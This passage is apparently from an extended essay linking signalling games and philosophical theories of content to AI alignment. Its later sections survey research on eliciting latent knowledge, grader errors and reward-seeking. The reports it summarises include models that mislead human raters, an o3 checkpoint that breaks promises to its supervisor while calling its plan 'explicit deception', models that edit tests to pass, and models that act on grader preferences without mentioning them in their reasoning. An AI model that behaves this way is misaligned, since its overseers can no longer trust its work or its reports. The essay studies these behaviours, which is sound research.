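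This is a signalling game of the type the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender observes a state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver observes the signal and chooses an act. The machines could always succeed by using blue for good coins and yellow for bad ones, or the other way round. They could also end up babbling, in which case the sender ignores the coin, the receiver ignores the lamp, and they succeed half the time by luck.

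The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied whether simple reinforcement could lead to a code. In the model, the sender has one urn for good coins and one for bad coins, each containing a blue ball and a yellow ball. The receiver has one urn for each colour of the lamp, each containing an "accept" ball and a "reject" ball. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the type drawn to the same urn, and if they fail, they leave the urns unchanged.

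If good and bad coins are equally common, the first rounds might go like this:

| Round | Coin | Lamp | Gate | Result | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | blue | rejects | success | 51.4% |
| 2 | good | blue | rejects | failure | 51.4% |
| 3 | good | yellow | accepts | success | 55.6% |

After the first round, the sender's urn for bad coins contains two blue balls and one yellow, and the receiver's blue urn contains two "reject" balls and one "accept". The chance of success with a bad coin is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 61.1%. The chance with a good coin falls to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 41.7%, because blue now favours rejection. The average is barely above the original 50%. The success in round 3 helps more, because it gives yellow the opposite use.

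If the lamp had been blue in round 3 and the gate had still accepted the coin, the machines would have earned the same reward, but their chance of success would have gone back to 50%. The sender would have favoured blue for both types of coin, and the lamp would have carried no information. One way to measure how far the sender has moved towards a code is

D = (blue balls for good coins × yellow balls for bad coins) − (yellow balls for good coins × blue balls for bad coins)

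D is negative when blue goes with bad coins and positive when blue goes with good ones. D starts at 0, is −1 after round 1 and −3 after round 3. The alternative third round would have returned D to 0.

In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that when the two states are equally likely and the urns start as described, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2. Their proof tracks the proportions of balls in the urns, which on average stop changing only if D is 0 or the code is perfect. But D = 0 is unstable, because chance draws push the machines slightly towards one code and reinforcement then tends to push them further the same way. The theorem covers only the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that the machines will learn quickly.

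The result is a convention in much the sense that Leibo and colleagues take from Millikan. The machines keep using blue for bad coins because of the weight of precedent, which here consists of the balls added after past successes. Nobody knew this code before the machines developed it, whereas the parents in Sellars's account could teach a child their language because they already spoke it.

### Where learning gets stuck

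With more states and signals, the same rule can leave the machines only partly successful. Suppose they have to sort £1 coins, £2 coins and worthless discs, all equally common, into three trays, and the lamp can also turn green. The sender might come to use blue for both £1 and £2 coins, and either yellow or green for discs. The receiver then puts every disc in the right tray but can only guess when the lamp is blue, so they succeed two-thirds of the time. Using green only for £2 coins would distinguish them from £1 coins, but whenever the sender tries green for a £2 coin, the receiver puts the coin in the tray for discs and neither machine gets a reward.

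In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that the average payoff in such games tends to rise and eventually settles, but not necessarily at the maximum. The final code can contain synonyms, like yellow and green here, and bottlenecks, like blue, which stands for two states. But a signal that stands for two states can't also be one of several synonyms for either of them, so the sender can't go on using both blue and green for £2 coins if it also uses blue for £1 coins.

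Even with two states, whether the machines learn a full code depends on how common each state is. If nine coins in ten are bad, a gate that always rejects is right 90% of the time whatever the lamp shows, and reinforcement may not move the machines beyond that. Learning rules that gradually forget old successes do better at finding a full code. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) tests other simple learning rules on seven families of small signalling games and finds that they converge fully in some and only partly in others. In some of these families, the only stable outcome is the sender using the same signal in both states, so learners can converge fully without communicating anything.

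### Languages between neural networks

Researchers in emergent communication study similar games with neural networks instead of urns. In the basic version that *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) describes, a sender turns an input into a message, a receiver tries to recover the input from the message, and training adjusts both networks to improve the recovery. Researchers usually ask how much the resulting languages resemble human ones.

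In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) gave their agents only a small set of symbols, so the agents had to combine them much as people combine sounds into words. The agents' languages tended to express several grammatical attributes in one form, as human languages often do. In English, for instance, the "-s" in "walks" marks the present tense, the third person and the singular. Constraints modelled on human sound systems also encouraged the agents to build words by adding parts one after another. The agents had no human language to copy, but the researchers chose the attributes and the constraints, so the similarity depended partly on their choices.

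A sender that only uses a lamp to name the coin has nothing else to learn. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) places agents in a shared world where they have to find food together, so they learn what to say while they are learning how to act. Their signals can therefore be about more things, such as where a partner should go. By contrast, *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts pretrained image-and-text models to develop special languages for a task and tests how hard these are for outsiders to interpret. Such languages may be opaque, but they are weak evidence about concepts that nobody supplied, because the models had already learned from human language.

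### How much does the criterion determine?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that the content of AlphaZero's internal states comes from its trainers. The trainers chose winning as the goal, and training keeps a state only if it helps to win, so perhaps every such state means "this helps to win".

This confuses why training keeps a state with what the state is about. Training keeps a bird's state that responds to red pellets because it leads to food, but on Dretske's account the state stands for red pellets. Similarly, two states can both help AlphaZero win and still have different content. If one responds to a threat of checkmate and the other to a pair of bishops, they occur in different positions and lead to different moves. AlphaZero also has a state that is plausibly about winning, its prediction of the result. The vectors that Schut and colleagues found are harder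 to classify, because the researchers fitted each one to separate lines of play that AlphaZero preferred from lines it didn't. Some of these vectors may partly stand for a good position in general.

The lamp is a clearer case of content that the reward leaves open. Swapping blue and yellow throughout would leave every reward the same, so only the history of successes can explain why blue stands for bad coins rather than good ones. The reward does explain why the colours have anything to do with good and bad coins. The operator also had the concept of a good coin before the machines did, so the machines invented only a code for it, whereas AlphaZero seems to have learned distinctions that its trainers hadn't made.

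Chance also affects what AlphaZero learns. McGrath and colleagues studied how it plays the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two others strongly favored the alternative. But when the researchers probed a second training run for human chess concepts, the concepts had developed in much the same way as in the first. The same reward seems to lead to similar concepts where chess itself makes some positions better than others.

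That supports the sceptic up to a point, since changing the criterion would change the concepts. However, people can choose a criterion without knowing everything that satisfies it. Mathematicians who choose a set of axioms don't know all the theorems that follow, and the people who decided that checkmate wins didn't know every kind of position that leads to it. AlphaZero's trainers fixed what its concepts had to be useful for, but the structure of chess largely determined which concepts were useful.

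A trainer leaves more room for new concepts when she rewards a distant result than when she judges each step. Suppose the operator gives the sorter a camera and a larger network, and rewards it only at the end of each month, according to how many of its coins the bank accepts. The sorter might learn to detect a tiny flaw that one forger's equipment leaves on coins and that neither she nor the bank has noticed. She couldn't have supplied the concept of that flaw, and she has no opinion about the flaw for the sorter to copy. But the sorter's internal state that detects the flaw could represent the flaw itself, forgery, or coins that the bank will refuse.

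## Does the agent represent the fact or the trainer's verdict on it?

The uncertainty about what the flaw detector represents also arises in biology. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, many of which are flies. The state that makes a frog snap might represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor imagined surroundings in which all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies would then have helped frogs as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the history of selection wouldn't determine which of the two the state represents. The difference matters when a frog snaps at a lead pellet, because its state is wrong if it represents a fly or food, but right if it represents something small, dark and moving.

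The problem remains even without Fodor's assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detector helped frogs by responding to small, dark, moving things, which led the frogs to catch them and so get food. Each step helped the detector spread, so each could be what the detector is for. This is the indeterminacy of content, in which the facts that should settle what a state represents fit more than one answer.

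The coin sorter's "accept" state poses the same problem as the frog's, with the operator's approval as a further candidate.

### Theories of content applied to the operator's approval

Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The bacteria then misrepresent their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that content becomes determinate when a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because no fixed list of cues then covers every way it could do so.

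Suppose the operator keeps retraining the sorter as the Mint issues new coins and withdraws old ones. No single combination of weight and stamp is common to the whole training, so Dretske's proposal counts against the reading that the sorter represents such a combination. But legal tender and the operator's approval are both common to it, and the proposal doesn't help us choose between them.

Karen Neander held that a perceptual state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes a change in it. A frog's eyes and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value, so on this theory the frog represents something small, dark and moving. The sorter's state would again represent weight and stamp. It could not represent the operator's approval, which comes too late to cause it. A language model may be different, because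 a prompt can reveal what the rater believes, and a state of the model could respond to that. But Neander's theory covers only perception, and some thoughts are about things that can't cause them, such as tomorrow.

On Millikan's theory, a state represents whatever had to be true for the response to do its job. Frogs got fed by snapping only when there was food, so the frog's state represents food. The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The theory therefore implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen one and would join a crowd of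 snorf that had a red flag. Pietroski thought this was plainly the wrong answer, but Millikan accepts it.

The sorter is in much the same position as the kimu. It can't detect the operator, but it was rewarded for accepting coins because she approved them. If reward plays the part for the sorter that food plays for the frog, Millikan's theory seems to favour approval over legal tender, because the operator approved every coin that earned a reward and only most of those coins were legal tender. Defenders of Millikan exclude gravity, which frogs also need, as a background condition because it is there whether or not the frog's state occurs. That reason doesn't exclude the operator's approval, which varies from coin to coin.

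Millikan also holds that a state can't represent a condition if the system receives no information about it. She uses this to answer the objection that the frog's state would have to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". The same rule would exclude the operator's random slips from what the sorter's state represents, since no sensor reading predicts them, but it wouldn't exclude a mistake the operator makes every time on a recognisable type of coin.

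Shea's answer depends on which outcome training stabilised. His example of the child who claps because it makes a parent smile suggests that winning approval could be one. Even then, the state that triggers the clapping might represent that the parent is watching, and the sorter's state might represent something about the coin that explains how the sorter wins approval. Shea also allows that designers can give a system its function, so if the sorter's makers intended it to let in legal tender, its state is wrong about a forgery even when the operator passes it.

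Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no fully determinate content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman (2021) regards the indeterminacy as something like vagueness and doubts that it extends to human beliefs. Accepting indeterminacy is sensible for a sorter with three parameters, but less satisfactory for a system that answers questions its trainer can't check, because different readings of the system's state then predict different answers.

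### Translating and simulating

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the theft in some way.

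The engineers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score:

- **A direct translator** works out what the predictor's state implies about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
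- **A human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer whenever the person is right. If the thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues call the task of obtaining the translator "eliciting latent knowledge", because the information the person lacks is already in the system.

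### Fifty mistakes in a thousand coins

The two reporters tie only if the people who supply the training answers make no mistakes. For example, suppose the coin sorter has a third sensor that detects a coin's metal, so it can distinguish genuine coins from the forgery that the operator always passes. To simplify the arithmetic, she now gives it 1 point when its decision to accept or reject a coin matches her verdict, and 0 otherwise. She misjudges 50 coins in 1,000.

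| Operator's mistakes | Sorter that tracks the fact | Sorter that tracks the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50, all on the recognisable forgery | 950 | 1,000 |
| 50, at random | 950 on average | 950 on average |

When the mistakes are random, she has a 5% chance of misjudging each coin, and nothing about a coin shows whether she will misjudge it. The best guess about her verdict is always the fact, so the two sorters make the same decisions. A sorter that tried to match her mistakes by going against the fact on 50 random coins would average only 950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.05 = 905 points.

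The sorter can score more by copying a mistake even if she doesn't always make it. If she passes the forgery 60% of the time, accepting all 50 earns 30 points on average and rejecting them earns 20. If she passes it 40% of the time, the figures are reversed. The sorter scores more by copying her mistake when she is wrong more than half the time about coins that it can pick out.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves more generally that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every optimal agent gives the evaluator's answer. Mistakes are learnable if, given what the agent observes, the best guess about the truth sometimes differs from the best guess about what the evaluator will say. In the proof, the agent still has an accurate model of the world, so it represents both the fact and the verdict, and the verdict determines its answer. A large network has room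 for both, unlike the simple sorter, which has only one internal state.

Experiments with language models broadly agree with the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. They use a simple measure of how much of the signal survives random errors:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer gets the reward and ρ⁻ is the chance that a right answer doesn't. If both are 5%, J is 0.9, and an idealised analysis predicts that learning goes in the same direction as with error-free rewards, at nine-tenths of the speed. At J = 0, nothing can be learned. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J 0.2, and the model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

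Errors that a model could learn to trigger did far more damage. Egashira and colleagues gave a model arithmetic problems and a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Random errors can also do harm, and another model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still positive, at 0.4.

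Real grading errors are often predictable. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real-world errors in training labels as systematic and ambiguous rather than purely random. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that graders had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Graders usually rejected these correct answers because of their language, formatting or notation, which a model can learn to change.

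Christiano and colleagues nevertheless thought mistakes in the data would be easier to solve than the tie between the two reporters. A trainer can limit penalties to answers she is confident are wrong, use another AI system to point out how she might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that most affect what the reporter learns. The coin operator could withhold judgement on any coin she was unsure about. But she is sure the forgery is genuine, so this wouldn't help with it unless somebody prompted her to look again.

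A score of 1,000 also doesn't prove that the sorter represents the operator's verdict. A sorter that ignores the metal and goes by weight and stamp would earn the same score. Suppose the sorter also has an input showing who is on duty, and a colleague of the operator always refuses the forgery. If the sorter learns to accept the forgery on the operator's shifts and reject it on the colleague's, weight and stamp alone can't explain what it does. Its state would then depend on who is judging as well as on the coin, as the human simulator's answers do.

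### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues developed their ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where the method would produce the simulator. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, because the aim is a method that works however training shapes the system.

To improve the training answers, the builder could start by having someone operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would get them right, for example by checking each of a hundred software flaws a person could have thought of. It would still fail when a plan depended on physics that no human understands.

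AI assistants could extend what people understand, but training a network might be a far more efficient way to discover some facts than any process people can follow. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. The breaker replies that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people could no longer use it to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties that depend on how a reporter works as well as what it answers:

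| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translation can become more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
| Computation | The simulator must reason through that model for every question | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap, and translating from a huge predictor expensive |
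| Use of late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may settle what a person will believe before it settles what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor, but the simulator needs only its videos | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
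| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when a person could see it | A simulator could learn to look consistent to people |

In the counterexample about late stages, a thief rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to stop as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

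These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues considered their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive, and they left open whether a clever choice of training cases could make a penalty on computation work. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

### Progress since 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still treats the problem as open in 2026, but makes part of it precise. Besides its result about learnable mistakes, the paper has a lemma about objectives that agree in training, which it applies to the two reporters. A method that is indifferent between equally successful agents may produce the simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, provided the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation.

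The theorem is less final than the paper's title suggests, because the 2021 penalties were attempts to avoid that indifference. The paper itself suggests providing feedback with tools that examine a network's internal states. But the theorem also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues were especially worried about a predictor that has no variable for the diamond.

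In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried describing the evaluator to the model during training, including the evaluator's weaknesses, and then describing an ideal evaluator when they used the model. They hope that a model which knows how verdicts depend on the evaluator will also know what an ideal evaluator would say.

One experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, which had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, and a label in the prompt indicated the level of the reward for agreeing. After training, the label described an evaluator who gave nothing for false agreement, a level the model had never seen. The model then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained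 without labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

This is modest evidence, because whenever s was below 1, the truthful answer already earned more reward in training, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. The method also requires the trainer to know how unreliable her verdicts are. The coin operator could label the shifts on which she was tired, but she couldn't label her mistake about the forgery because she didn't know she had made it.

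### Simplicity and what the network already represents

When the operator makes no mistakes, both sorters earn the same reward, so other features of the learning process determine which one training produces. Even when she makes predictable mistakes, the 50 extra points may not be decisive. Harris and colleagues review evidence that neural networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training. They suggest that a model may not learn a trainer's errors if the intended rule is simpler than a rule that includes them.

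In the forgery example, simplicity favours tracking the verdict, because a sorter can match the operator's verdicts by weight and stamp but also needs the metal reading to track the fact. Suppose instead that the operator's 50 mistakes each involve one coin of a different, unrelated type, and that she would always make the same mistake about that type. A verdict-tracking sorter would have to learn 50 exceptions. If the training method in effect subtracts 2 points for each exception, that sorter scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, while the fact-tracking sorter scores 950. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about the reporter: if training already favours the translator, it can still produce the translator when the data contain some mistakes.

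What counts as simple also depends on which features the network already has. Harris and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models avoided some but not all of the weaker models' errors. They did better if they were first trained further on material related to the task, without the weaker models' answers. This fits the idea that a trainer's imperfect verdicts can bring out a concept the model already has.

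The same advantage can help the simulator. A system that predicts what people will do needs a good model of people, and Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. If the coin operator replaced her sorter with a pretrained language model, it might start with features for both the legal status of the round pound and what most people think that status is. Fifty predictable mistakes in a thousand could then be enough to favour the feature for what people think.

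## What happens when fact and verdict are pulled apart in trained models?

As long as a trainer's verdicts are right, a model earns the same rewards whether it tracks the facts or the verdicts, so experimenters have to find or create cases where the two disagree. They can then observe what the model does or look for internal states that track one or the other. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because a model that gives a false answer its raters like may or may not have information about the truth.

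Suppose a customer tells the coin operator's language model that he is sure his round pound is still legal tender, and the model agrees. This may be what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If the model gives the right answer to someone who asks about the same coin without expressing an opinion, it evidently has information about the coin's legal status, and the first customer's opinion changed its answer. If it gives both people the wrong answer, it may lack that information.

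Sycophancy is directed at the user, who may not decide the reward. Users and raters are easy to confuse in training on human feedback, since a rater reads an answer much as a user would. But when a model learns to write code or solve mathematics problems, a program often gives the reward, and what earns reward may then differ from what any user wants.

### Raters who can't check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early study of what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people reward answers they can't reliably judge. The models answered questions and wrote programs, and after training, their wrong answers were more convincing to human evaluators.

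Rewarding approval can favour making wrong answers more convincing over getting more answers right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of a model's 100 answers are right, and that raters approve 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The model gets 40 + 15 = 55 approvals. If it learned enough to get ten more answers right, it would get 48 + 12 = 60. If it learned nothing about the subject but presented its wrong answers well enough for raters to approve half of them, it would get 40 + 25 = 65.

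The researchers suspected that the imperfect reward was to blame, so they also trained models with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, whatever people thought of them. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reward for answering questions did not encourage better explanations, and the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, which led evaluators to say they were unsure.

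This control is good evidence that the models became misleading because of what the raters rewarded, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself. It also shows that being right and seeming right are partly separate skills. But the study doesn't establish that the models represented either the facts or the raters' verdicts. A model could learn to sound confident because confident answers earned more reward, without representing a rater or which of its answers were wrong.

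Later researchers tried to fill both gaps. In 2025, some compared what models assert with what they appear to believe. In 2026, others tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor of a deployed model. By this definition, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was not reward-seeking, because it had no beliefs about what gave it reward.

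The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model complies. But the model may not believe the statement, and a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Someone who saw only the final answer would have concluded that it was loyal to users.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs through further training. They wrote a description of an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks. A language model extracted facts from the description and turned them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model they were testing to predict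 this text, as in pretraining. The documents covered only what graders or other authorities prefer. If they had also described AI models complying with those preferences, the model might simply have imitated the descriptions.

A belief about the grader can spread to beliefs about other people. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. In a similar case from early trials, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style.

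To rule out such inferences, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotes, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes f, users prefer it)

where R is the share of programs in which the model uses f. Suppose the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of 0, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. Since a share that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, the researchers usually converted each share to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting.

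Besides quotation marks, the experiments used two ways of building a list and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a correct answer, which makes them convenient for measurement but also means that the experiments set the grader's verdict against other people's wishes rather than against a fact.

Before testing models whose motives they didn't know, Højmark and colleagues tried the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority every time. With the version trained to please the grader, for instance, the gap between grader and users was 81 points for one way of building lists. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers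 attribute this to the user-trained version rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Even so, changes in the gap seem more reliable than its absolute size.

### Early and late versions of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. None had received safety training. The four authorities were the grader, users, leadership and EU law, which the researchers expected to matter little to a model writing code. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

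On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps among the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. That counts against the idea that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to any authority they read about. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on one set of tasks about promises, but it was smaller on two other sets, where the evidence was mixed, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

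In the promise tasks, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job. The researchers gave some copies of the model documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Other copies learned the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

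| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint broke 87% of its promises in one condition and 9% in the other, so its odds of breaking a promise (the share broken divided by the share kept) were about 6.7 and 0.1. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on which authority it thought wanted honesty, while the early checkpoint's depended on this only a little.

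The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks barely changed its behavior. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. Both sets of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty makes any model think more about keeping promises. This would affect both conditions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

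In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model's reasoning included both the leadership's view that a broken commitment is a failure even if the task gets done and the expectation that the grader would run tests and fail an unfinished program. The model described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead. Here it represented both what it was doing and how the grader would judge the result, and its behaviour followed the expected verdict. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

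The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Again, the early checkpoint's behaviour depended only slightly on what it had learned about the grader, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The models were rewarded when their programs passed automatic tests, and they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. For one way of building lists, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents had nothing to do with editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general than that one trick. Redwood's researchers had independently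 formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi.

### A replication that found no effect

All the evidence about the course of training comes from a single run of one family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests.

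Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, which is how vigji interprets the result, but the result would look the same if the documents had failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that on a new model it would be unclear whether a null result was due to the model or the recipe. Some of their models could answer direct questions about the grader's preferences but still failed to recall them while working on a task. The replication is therefore a reason not to generalise from o3 to every model trained this way, but weaker evidence that Olmo follows its users' wishes.

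Positive results have alternative explanations too. The documents about the grader might have been more believable or more attractive than those about its rivals, which would inflate the gap for every checkpoint. That can't easily explain why the gap grew during training, since all the checkpoints were trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but found that neither adequately explained the change. Training on the documents also creates a new model, and the researchers didn't check widely for side effects on unrelated tasks.

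A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research blog post about the motives that training might produce, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several related motives about as plausible. The measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other objective from retraining, because in both cases the model's beliefs about the grader change what it does.

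### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expected agents to track the grader's preferences more as training went on, because doing so earns reward in almost any environment. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, adds that the variety of the training should matter.

If training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts at one kind of task, it can reinforce a task-specific habit 1,000 times. If those attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, it can reinforce each such habit only ten times. A model could succeed at all 100 by working out what the grader checks, so training could still reinforce that strategy up to 1,000 times. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Plotting initial rarity against the variety needed for reward-seeking to dominate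 gives a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to compare and test such arguments. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked it against several training pipelines and models.

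Doing what the user intends and working out what the grader checks are both strategies that work across environments. Variety in training favours both over narrow habits, so it doesn't by itself explain why a model would learn to focus on the grader. Mistakes in grading could explain it. If each of 100 graders has a different flaw, a model that memorises flaws would have to learn 100 exceptions to exploit them all, and it couldn't exploit a grader it had never encountered. A model that had learned to work out how its grader operates could exploit a new one on the first attempt. More kinds of task therefore make it harder to memorise graders' mistakes and more useful to reason about them.

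Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun because it penalised agents that ran to the right wherever the coin was. For language models, more varied tasks penalise reward-seeking only if the graders can tell that something is wrong. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too.

### What models write about their graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about how they will be scored. In one case reported by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but extra information in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model noted the conflict and gave an even number. Another model found a hidden grading program that checked for a certain code pattern, and added that pattern to a program that didn't need it.

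On tasks designed to reveal actions aimed at the grader, two o3 checkpoints took such actions in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in 30–32%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a checkpoint acted on the grader's preference without writing about the grader. The true share could be much higher, because some transcripts with reasoning about the grader may have ended in an ordinary action.

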